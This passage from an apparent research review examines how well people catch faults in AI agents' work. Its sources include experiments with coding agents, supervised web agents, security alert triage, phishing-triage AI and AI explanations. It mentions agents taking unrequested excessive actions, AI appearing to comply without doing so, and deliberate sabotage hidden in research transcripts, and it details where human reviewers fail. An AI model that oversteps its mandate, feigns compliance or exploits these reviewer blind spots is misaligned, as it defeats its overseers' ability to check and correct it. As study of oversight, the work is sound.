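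Those rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.8, well above the invented reviewer's 1.03. If the same rates applied to whole runs, a reviewer of the invented month would catch 12 of the 20 faulty runs and wrongly flag about 590 sound ones, so about 2% of flags would be right. But whole runs are much harder to judge than these actions. Participants read a plain-language description of one action at a time and spent about eight seconds on each. They may also have wanted some of the excessive actions. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had requested the call. Without that action, participants blocked 68% of the excessive actions. Personal preference would matter less for a compliance officer applying a written rule.

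In Yan's experiment, a second group of 44 people reviewed only the actions that an AI model referred to them. The model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. Participants approved 46% of the excessive actions, so the model and participants together blocked 53.9%, no better than people who reviewed every action. As in the invented month, a filter that caught every excessive action did not reduce the reviewers' own misses.

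| Experiment | Who checked | What they checked | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of items with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with some Python | Programs from a coding agent | 39% of silent errors | Not reported | Two thirds, half of them visible |
| Wu and colleagues, chat view | 20 weekly users of agents | Finished office tasks | 30% | Not measurable | All |
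| Yan, every action | 34 adults outside the software industry | Single actions before they ran | 60% | 6% | 39% |

Faults were common in all three experiments, so reviewers who seldom see one may not match these rates.

### Where the checking fails

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error, but much of this checking could not have revealed the error. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, rerunning the example they had been given or telling the agent to check its own code. In 40, they examined something the task made risky, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the error. In five of those 35, they had the evidence on the screen but didn't understand what it meant.

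The refund error shows how specific a useful check has to be. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, and a test with a cancelled charge sounds relevant but gives the right answer. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposes the error, because the balance should be zero and isn't. Similarly, an officer reviewing the accounts-payable run could confirm that the payment went through, the invoice matches its purchase order and the amount is correct, but none of these checks could reveal that nobody phoned the supplier.

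Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their recordings. Participants who looked only at the agent's output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the output and the original request, did so in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own way of checking, so part of this gap may come from those who compared sources also being more careful in other ways. One participant accepted the CV screening because the folder held three CVs and the results had three rows, and compared this to reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

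The same participants also reviewed some runs with a diagram of the agent's steps, and judged correctly in 15 of those 23 sessions. The diagram helped a lot when the error left a visible gap in it. In one task, the agent should have written to three sheets, but the diagram showed only two branches. It helped little when the error lay in a fact that looked normal. One CV gave a fictional location, which the agent took to be in Europe, and three of six people caught this with the diagram, compared with two of six without it. A missing call-back would leave a gap in the diagram, while the misleading "bank verified" field would look normal. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also missed small but important errors in long step-by-step displays.

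In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is time spent repairing the error, so a slower reviewer would not necessarily catch twice as much. More tellingly, successful participants spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for unsuccessful ones, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups. A company that judges its reviewers by clicks and comments per hour may therefore reward the less effective ones.

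### Confidence and the decision to escalate

Escalation works only if reviewers notice that they are unsure, and these participants seldom did. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where participants failed to fix a silent error, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the error (4.30 in the first round and 4.22 in the second) or not (4.12 and 3.94). Reviewers told to escalate whenever their confidence fell below 4 would not have escalated most of these errors.

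Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and the average rating was 4.14 for errors they caught and 3.49 for errors they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher for the one they caught. The ratings were not useful for comparing people, because someone who always answers "5" isn't necessarily more careful than someone who usually answers "3". But a rating of 3 is a useful warning when it comes from a reviewer who normally gives 5.

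People can also feel in control of an agent while approving things they shouldn't. The remaining 35 participants in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had no rules and judged every action, yet they reported about as much control. Yan could not establish why they approved more.

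### What the checker needs to know

The programming experiment offers the most direct evidence on expertise. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of their silent errors, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginners' figure represents only two fixed errors, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the overall trend was statistically significant. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. People who often handed long tasks to AI agents were not measurably better at catching the agent's mistakes than people who seldom did.

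Knowledge of the work mattered in this experiment and familiarity with the tool didn't. This looks encouraging for compliance officers, who know the work, but they may not know the language in which an agent's work is written. Python was both the subject that participants had to understand and the language of the agent's work, so we can't tell from the experiment which kind of knowledge made advanced programmers better.

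Technical experience does not guarantee success on long records either. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 auditors with varying machine-learning experience did not reliably beat chance at spotting deliberate sabotage in full research records. The records came from a human researcher standing in for an AI.

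A fairly simple experiment could settle the matter for compliance work. Researchers would give the same accounts-payable traces to compliance officers and engineers, and give half of each group a one-page guide to the agent's tools and database fields. Companies need better documentation if the guide closes most of the gap between officers and engineers, and different reviewers if it doesn't.

### Feedback and visible failures

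After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their three programs had turned out. In the second round, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent errors (51.4%), up from 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first. They went beyond the compulsory test in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but their checks seem to have improved. They produced evidence of the error in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognised the error in 54%, up from 31%. Only the rises in recognition and repairs were statistically clear after adjusting for the difficulty of each task.

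The feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Every participant received it, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of practice alone. Some participants also worked out what kind of study they were in. One who had failed a task suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully from then on. Reviewers at work could react similarly if told that faults had been planted in their queue, which would be a benefit if the effect lasted. The experiment covered only one session, so it didn't test this. Average confidence hardly changed (4.17 to 4.09), even though many participants had just learned that their judgement was wrong.

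Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct program came in between. If this effect is real, one good result is enough to restore trust, and warning reviewers about last week's faulty run will do little for today's review.

The samples are too small to give this result much weight. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. The statistical test only just reached the usual threshold (*p* = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent errors whether the visible failure in that round came earlier or later. That comparison is also hard to interpret, because everybody had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

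### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some organisations have people watch an agent while it works instead of reading the record afterwards. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on 16 websites they built, each with one manipulative design feature, such as pre-ticked boxes or a sign-up page that falsely appears compulsory. Their 22 adult participants, recruited through social media and word of mouth, did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator, a 2025 OpenAI agent that clicks and types in a web browser, on the other eight. Participants watched a recording of the agent, letting the video run if they approved and skipping the task if they disagreed. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

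Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that supervisors did better than people working alone in only ten. They did worse in two, and in the other four both groups avoided the trick every time. In some tasks the gains were large. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% with boxes ticked in advance and from 45% to 82% with confusingly worded questions, though each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

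The agent may also account for much of the supervisors' success. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator worked without a supervisor. It avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors' avoidance rates were 91% or higher on the same 11, but 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25% on the other five. They still beat people working alone on four of those five, so the request for confirmation may have helped. But on three of the five, where the agent left the decision to human judgement, supervisors let the trick succeed at least half the time.

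The study also found drawbacks to supervising an agent. Participants tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation after 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping protected them that time, but because they avoided the trick without recognising it, nobody could explain the fault.

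A trace narrows attention even further than a live view does. Someone supervising Operator could have looked at the rest of the page, but a reviewer of the accounts-payable run sees the supplier file that the agent opened but not the others. If a second record for Norvale Packaging carries a fraud warning, the officer can find it only by searching the company's own system, and the participants in this study seldom looked beyond what the agent showed them.

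### Do trained annotators agree on what went wrong?

All these experiments began with a fault that the researchers had planted or confirmed. With ordinary traces somebody first has to decide what counts as the fault, and people who are trained and paid to do this often disagree. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is calculated like this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answer occurs. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more annotators. By convention, values between about 0.4 and 0.6 count as moderate agreement, those up to 0.8 as substantial, and higher ones as almost perfect.

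Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two officers each flag 10% of runs. By chance alone they would agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly because both pass nearly everything. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, so a manager told only the 90% figure would probably think the agreement was better than it is. When annotators choose one step from a hundred, they would almost never agree by chance, so kappa is close to the plain percentage.

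*TRAJDEBUG* reports a pilot study in which three computer-science undergraduates looked for mistakes in 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total. The students had practised on other runs first. They could mark a step as wrong only if they could cite specific evidence, such as a broken instruction. A remark like "the agent seems off-track" did not count. Even under these rules, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.538. It fell to 0.378 when they judged whether each mistake persisted, had no effect, or was later repaired by the agent.

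That further judgement matters because a reviewer who finds a mistake in a long trace has probably found one that didn't cause the failure. The students unanimously marked 381 mistakes, more than seven per run, but only one in each run was decisive. The agent later repaired 205 of the other 331.

Other collections vary widely:

| Collection | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG*, customer service | Which step caused the failure | *κ* = 0.91 |
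| Rahman and colleagues | Whether a run contained a mistake; where the first one was | *κ* = 0.77; 0.73 |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, programming | Which step caused the failure | *κ* = 0.67 |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, pilot | Whether a step was a mistake | *κ* = 0.54 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which step caused the failure | 40.3% of pairs chose the same step |

Several things help explain the unusually high agreement of 0.91 on the customer-service runs. Annotators received the correct task specification, a list of what had gone wrong in the end, and suggestions from three AI models. The suggestions may have pulled them towards the same answer, although no model's suggestions matched the final labels more than 77% of the time. Annotators of the programming runs had similar help, but those runs were about four times as long. Their agreement of 0.67 is also inflated, because the team calculated it after discarding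 24 of 110 runs, including those where no two annotators had chosen the same step.

The customer-service runs also came with written policies, like those a compliance officer applies. In one run of 49 steps, a traveller with $200 to spend wanted a better seat. At step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, for $152, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin class for every flight in a reservation. The booking system then tried to charge for both flights, the payment failed, and the agent kept trying other ways to pay until it handed the traveller to a human. The annotators placed the decisive error at step 25, though someone reading backwards from the end would see a payment problem. An airline employee who knew the cabin rule could have identified the same error without any machine-learning training.

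Reviewers who agree about a step may still explain it differently. The customer-service annotators also classified whether each decisive error contradicted the task's instructions, something earlier in the run, or another part of the same step. Kappa for that classification was only 0.41. A company that collects both verdicts and reasons from its officers should expect the reasons to vary more.

The lowest figure comes from *The Compliance Gap* (2026), in which ten volunteers had only the AI's own words to go on. They read 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged whether the AI had followed instructions about how to do its work or had only appeared to. Their agreement was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.13), and their majority vote failed to recognise any of the 15 responses in which the AI had complied. The task was deliberately hard, but an officer faces much the same one when a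 trace contains the sentence "supplier phoned, details confirmed" and the company keeps no phone log to check it against.

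## Experiments with people reading security logs and alerts

People judge an AI's work poorly when they have only the AI's own words as evidence. Security analysts, by contrast, read logs, in which software writes a line for each login, connection or file change, with almost no prose. An intrusion detection system (IDS) scans these lines and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. An analyst then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague.

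Reading security logs and alerts resembles reviewing agent traces in that the records are long, most of what they show is harmless, and the first person to look is often junior. Researchers can also establish the right answer by attacking a test network or inserting the traffic of an old attack into current logs.

Ordinary working records rarely show for certain whether an alert was a real attack, because the analyst's verdict is usually the only answer available. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, tested sorting software on 74,909 alerts that analysts had already judged. The category that the monitoring software gives each alert was enough to predict the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly. The categories may be accurate, but earlier verdicts may have shaped them, as Ghifiardi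 and Rachman warn, or analysts may have gone along with the category they saw. Experiments with planted attacks avoid this problem because the researchers know the correct answers in advance.

The participants in these experiments were students, IT staff and security analysts. The students' technical knowledge is probably closest to a compliance officer's, but the analysts, like compliance officers, check records for a living.

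### Does security expertise help?

Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), in *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, built a simplified intrusion detection system and had people with and without security knowledge use it to monitor events on a small network. Participants judged whether each event was malicious and whether the whole sequence was an attack. Those with more knowledge caught more of the malicious events and flagged fewer harmless ones. Knowledge made less difference to their judgement of the whole sequence. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez concluded that accurate decisions also require "situated knowledge", or familiarity with the particular network.

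If a log shows a login at 3 a.m. followed by a large file transfer, a security expert knows what each event could mean, but only someone who knows the company can say whether it runs backups at that hour. Judging the accounts-payable run also depends on knowing the company's call-back rule. The result is therefore mildly encouraging for officers, provided they can understand the individual events well enough to apply what they know about the company.

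*Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection* (Saeed, 2024) similarly compares university students with security professionals in Sudan. Each scenario had 20 events, seven of them malicious. The professionals caught about 55% of malicious events with 15% false detections, and the students caught 44% with 18%. The two groups did not differ when they judged whole scenarios.

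These figures are weak evidence, partly because the paper's counts don't match. It states that 35 students each judged ten scenarios and 40 professionals each judged three, which would come to 7,000 and 2,400 events. It reports 11,000 and 1,200, which would fit 55 students and 20 professionals. The students also worked in a university laboratory and the professionals online, so expertise wasn't the only difference between the two groups.

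Some logs are harder to read than others. *Human Factors in Webserver Log File Analysis* (Layman, Diffo and Zazworka, 2014) describes an experiment in which 65 IT professionals and novices read excerpts from six web-server logs. Their accuracy and time depended on the type of attack, much as detection of silent errors in the programming experiment depended on the error. People who did well used different fields of the log from people who did badly. This finding is useful for training because teaching an officer which fields matter may be much quicker than teaching network security, though the experiment didn't test whether such teaching works.

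### People and detectors together

Analysts usually start from a detector's alerts rather than reading raw logs from the beginning, so it matters whether they improve on the detector. Sommestad and Hunstad (2013), in *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, compared an intrusion detection system alone with a system administrator reviewing its output, while five networks came under attack over four days. The administrator significantly raised the share of alarms that corresponded to attacks, without significantly lowering the chance of detecting an attack. Someone who knows the systems can evidently filter out false alarms, but a person who only sorts alarms cannot find an attack that didn't trigger one.

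Newer detectors give a reason with their verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own product, an AI agent that sorts emails employees have flagged as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails, five of them malicious, using screenshots, attachments and lists of links.

The 52 analysts who worked without the AI caught about 79% of the malicious emails, but they also flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the AI had correctly cleared. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.2, slightly above the invented reviewer's 1.03. At these rates, a reviewer of the invented month would catch about 16 of the 20 faulty runs and wrongly flag nearly 3,500 sound ones. The payment scheme encouraged suspicion, since analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising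 a harmless one. A company that punishes missed faults but ignores false alarms should expect its officers to flag too many sound runs as well.

Another 56 analysts saw the AI's verdict and a short justification. They also knew that its "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible justification.

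| Planted AI mistake | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared a malicious email | 46% missed it | 17% missed it |
| Accused a harmless email | 54% wrongly flagged it | 48% wrongly flagged it |

Only the first difference was statistically clear. When the AI flagged activity as malicious, analysts seem to have checked the activity about as well as they would have without the AI, but they trusted the AI too much when it labeled activity harmless.

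The order of the emails may also have contributed. The group with the AI first saw the five emails that the AI had called malicious. The one it had wrongly cleared came at a random place among the 19 harmless emails that followed, where an analyst might no longer expect an attack. The other group saw its emails in random order.

Microsoft's product deals with this by closing the cleared reports, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that analysts would mostly agree with the AI anyway and that their time is better spent elsewhere. This is sensible if the AI rarely clears anything dangerous, but someone still has to check whether it does. A company could give reviewers a sample of the runs its filter cleared, mixed with other runs and with the verdicts hidden. It would learn more about the filter this way than by asking reviewers to confirm verdicts they can see.

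### What false alarms do to judgement

Axelsson expected security officers to stop responding to alarms that were mostly false. Layman and Roden (2023) ran the closest experimental test of this among these studies, reported in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited participants at an American university through computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two security courses, and analysed the results of 51 people. Each person judged 50 alarms, of which half were false for one group and 86% were false for the other.

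All the alarms in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. One true alarm showed logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers. A false alarm showed logins from Miami and London within an hour, but the Miami login came through a mobile network, and a phone abroad may still connect through its home country. Participants had a written playbook that explained such cases and gave typical travel times. They practised on five alarms first.

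| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 26 |
| True alarms among the 50 | 25 | 7 |
| True alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for all 50 (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision from 80% to 33% reflects the smaller share of true alarms shown to the second group, rather than worse judgement. The averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of false alarms, and the second about 23%. If the first group had kept its own rates but seen the second group's mix of seven true alarms and 43 false ones, it would have escalated about five true alarms and 12 false ones. Its precision would have been roughly 31%, no better than the second group's. Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw more real attacks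 became better at recognising harmless alarms, but the results can be explained without this.

A clearer drawback is that the second group took about 40% longer for the same number of alarms. One explanation Layman and Roden offer is that these participants saw too few true alarms to learn what one looked like, so they had to think more about each case. The two groups were equally confident, averaging 3.84 out of 5, although the second group's escalations were wrong far more often.

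It is unclear whether false alarms made people miss attacks. The average detection rate was nine percentage points lower in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.098), and the median was slightly higher. Each person in that group saw only seven true alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. It also lasted less than an hour, too short to show how people react to months of false alarms. Even the 86% share of false alarms is low compared with the invented month, in which 99.8% of runs are sound. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment on fraudulent emails in which detection got worse, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

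### A fixed procedure for checking alerts

The playbook contained every fact participants needed, but they didn't always use it. Four of the mobile-phone alarms were too hard for the group with 50% false alarms. The line explaining them was near the end of the playbook, and Roden and Layman suspect that people either skipped it or forgot it. A company that gives its officers a guide to the agent's database fields may have the same problem.

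A procedure can instead prompt reviewers to look at each kind of evidence in turn. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, developed one at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven. They recorded what an experienced analyst looked at when judging alerts, then revised the list until two more senior experts agreed with it. The result has 13 steps in four stages:

1. **Relevance.** The analyst checks whether the rule behind the alert detects a specific attack or only something vaguely suspicious, how old the rule is, and whether the affected system is one that the SOC has agreed to monitor.
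2. **Additional alerts.** The analyst looks up how often the same alert has fired before and why, then searches for other alerts involving the same machines at around the same time.
3. **Context.** The analyst reads the related logs, examines the data that passed between the two machines, finds out what kind of machine the target is, and checks whether its behaviour changed afterwards.
4. **Evidence of an attack.** The analyst identifies the suspected attack and what is known about the attacker, looks for signs that the attack succeeded, and considers how much it would matter to this customer.

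The procedure sets no thresholds, and the analyst still decides whether to escalate. For example, an alert from a vague rule that has often been wrong may still deserve escalation if the target starts contacting unfamiliar addresses.

Kersten and colleagues tested the procedure with ten junior analysts, whom the SOC had hired as interns from a university security programme. Five used it and five did not. The test set had 200 alerts, 178 from a customer's network and 22 from malware attacks that the researchers had inserted. Each analyst judged 80 alerts. A more senior analyst provided reference answers for 50 of the 200, including all 22 from the inserted attacks.

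| Correct judgements | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts worth escalating | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Alerts not worth escalating | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All alerts with a reference answer | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The probability of a correct answer was 92% with the procedure and 82% without it. The fall in errors, from 18% to 8%, is probably the more useful figure. The paper's summary describes analysts with the procedure as 2.5 times more likely to make an accurate assessment, but 2.5 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The odds of a correct answer were 92 to 8 (11.5) with the procedure and 82 to 18 (about 4.6) without it. After adjustment for the type of alert, the odds ratio was about 2.7.

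All of the improvement came from alerts worth escalating. Analysts with the procedure made no more mistakes than the others on the harmless alerts with reference answers, so it seems to have made them better at telling the two kinds of alert apart rather than just more suspicious. But they escalated 25 times among the other 150 alerts, compared with 15 times for analysts without the procedure. None of those alerts came from an inserted attack, so some of the extra escalations may have been false alarms.

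The analysts' notes suggest how the procedure helped. Analysts without it often dismissed an alert after a single observation. One dismissed a sign of contact with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, because the exchange contained only ten packets of data and the analyst thought anything under 50 was harmless. The researchers later learned that this cut-off was for password-guessing attacks. An analyst with the procedure also began with a prejudice, remarking that one type of alert was "never interesting for us", but correctly escalated the alert because of the other evidence.

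A structured search can also lead to the wrong decision. One analyst escalated a harmless scan because a single step lacked evidence, although almost all the other steps pointed towards dismissing it. Kersten and colleagues did not measure whether the procedure took longer, which would matter to an organisation with thousands of runs to review.

The experiment's design also limits what we can conclude from it. The first five recruits received the procedure and the next five did not, so the two groups may have differed in ability. The first group also received extra training and recorded an evaluation for every step, either of which could have improved their results even without the four stages. Three of the five analysts without the procedure accounted for 12 of that group's 15 missed attack alerts, while the other two did about as well as analysts who used it. The procedure may mainly help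 weaker reviewers, or the second group may have had more of them.

None of these studies tried an equivalent for agent traces, but one is easy to imagine for accounts payable. An officer would first check whether the run touched a controlled item such as bank details, then look for other runs involving the same supplier or sender. The officer would then check the supplier's file and the company's phone records, and finally look for evidence that someone made the call-back. An officer who had to enter that evidence on a form would be unlikely to overlook a missing call-back, but could still misread "bank verified: yes" unless the form explained what the field means.

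### Right decisions with wrong reasons

A meaningful review also requires the right reason for the decision, and working analysts did worst at giving one. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe six cases from that SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why.

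The analysts made 60 correct decisions out of 72, or 83%, but dismissing every alarm would have scored 67%, because four of the six were false. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions (37%) came with a correct explanation, which is 31% of all 72 decisions. The paper's headline figure is 39% because it leaves out three correct decisions for which the analyst gave no explanation.

| Case | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
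|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own security scanner (false alarm) | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' computers making permitted connections (false alarm) | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server (true alarm) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows computers checking their internet connection (false alarm) | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi device resending data on an unstable network (false alarm) | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, caught and quarantined (true alarm) | 10 | 4 |

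(The explanations in the table add up to 23, one more than the paper's total, which makes no real difference.)

The first case was easy to explain because one search of the company's equipment database identified the scanner. The second was harder. The developers' connections were harmless because of a special firewall rule, and understanding this required knowledge of how the company worked. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the second alarm, but only one could say why. Some confirmed that it had just felt normal. Similarly, an officer who approves an agent's run because it looks like all the others will probably also approve a fraudulent run that looks the same.

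The researchers rejected explanations such as "this is suspicious" and answers that repeated the name of the alarm. An explanation could not count as correct if the decision was wrong. Three reviewers assessed the explanations and agreed on 82% of them before discussing the rest.

Even the reference answers were not entirely settled. The paper treats the Windows case as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true one because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who dismissed the alarm were wrong and the three who didn't were right, and the overall score falls from 60 to 54 out of 72. If specialists with access to the company's systems can leave such a question open, a compliance officer will sometimes face runs for which nobody can give a definite answer.

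Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may have understood a case but struggled to explain their reasoning in writing. The analysts had about five minutes per case, which most said was too little, and they received no reward for a good answer. The 39% figure measures what they wrote, so it may understate what they knew. This distinction matters less to an organisation than it might seem, because whoever has to fix the problem usually has only the written reason to work from.

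Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. A participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, while one who reported little skill in security work gave several good ones. Another, who expressed high confidence, finished in 18 minutes and ignored most of the detailed fields. The three best performers compared several fields, checked them against the equipment database and looked for related events. Wu and colleagues' participants also did better when they compared sources, so comparing sources seems to matter in reviewing both logs and agents' work.

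Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the equipment database, and they had trouble finding it under time pressure. So giving an officer access to the phone log, the supplier file and the agent's full trace may not help much if each is in a different system. It would probably help more to show the relevant phone record next to the change of bank details, and to require the officer to cite it when approving the run.

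### How agent traces differ from security logs

An analyst who receives an alert knows where to start, but a reviewer who opens a complete trace first has to find the suspicious step, which may not be marked. Most of these experiments tested only the judgement that comes after this search, so their detection rates are probably higher than people reading whole traces would achieve. The web-server experiment is closer to reviewing a whole trace, because its participants had to pick out malicious activity from log excerpts.

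Attacks also usually leave something in a log, such as a connection to a strange address, while an agent's fault may be something it didn't do, like the missing call-back. A compliance officer has an advantage over a security analyst in spotting such omissions, at least when the company's rules prescribe the missing step.

The largest difference is that a trace contains reasons in plain language. A log records that a machine made a connection, and the analyst has to work out why. In the accounts-payable trace, the agent writes that the bank status is verified and the change can go ahead. An officer can read that sentence without technical training, so traces are much more approachable than network logs, but it also gives the officer a ready-made explanation. Some of Moosmann and colleagues' participants copied text from the monitoring software when they had to explain a decision, and an agent's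 message is far more persuasive than the name of an alarm. If a company asks its officers for written reasons, they may therefore repeat the agent's.

Bono planted wrong clearances in the AI's output, each with a justification that suited the email. Analysts who saw them missed the attack almost three times as often as those who worked without the AI. But the verdict, the justification and the order of the emails all differed between the two groups, so the trial cannot show how much of the increase came from the justification.

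## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people, have run many experiments in which some people see an AI's answer and others see the same answer with an explanation. This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Most participants were online workers, though one line of research used professional fraud analysts, whose job is close to a compliance officer's. In nearly all of the experiments, the AI gave a single answer, such as a price or a fraud score, so participants had far less to read than a reviewer of agent traces does.

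### Kinds of explanation and how to test them

Feature weights show how much each input moved an AI's answer. A fraud score for the Norvale payment might come with "new account number: +90" and "supplier for six years: −40". Programs such as LIME and SHAP estimate these weights after the AI has answered. Highlighting marks the part of a document that influenced the answer most, such as the line "bank verified: yes". Stated reasoning is the text a model writes to justify what it does, such as the agent's message that the bank status is verified. Agent traces contain a lot of stated reasoning and very few feature weights.

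A useful explanation leads people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. Total accuracy can rise even when an explanation fails to do this. Suppose an AI is right 90 times in 100 and a person working alone is right 80 times. If an explanation persuades the person to accept every AI answer, their accuracy rises to 90%, but they no longer catch any of the AI's errors. Researchers therefore need to report how often people accept wrong answers (overreliance) separately from how often they accept right ones.

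These experiments also need a comparison group that sees the AI's answer without the explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier hospital experiment for lacking one. Five anaesthetists were better at spotting the risk of low blood oxygen with an explained AI prediction than with no AI, but the prediction alone might have produced the whole gain.

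Some newer experiments on stated reasoning measure error detection directly. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, then whether they agreed with the verdict and trusted the model. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) required people who rejected an answer to mark the step where it went wrong. A company would want the same from an officer who flags a run.

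### Apartments, beer reviews and meals

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how it works. In the study, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, but only some people saw the formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom. Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it much too high.

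People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Those who saw a short version with two inputs were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had not simply failed to understand it. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices. It disappeared in a third, where people estimated every price before they saw the model, and in a fourth when a red notice pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

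A similar notice could tell an officer that an agent changed a supplier's bank details, but somebody has to know in advance which cases need one. The researchers knew because they had studied the formula and designed the odd apartment to exploit its weakness.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Some of the 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, while others answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve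 accuracy in any of the three tasks.

That flat result combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Better explanations didn't prevent this. For the law questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone. A language model can also write a competent argument for a wrong answer.

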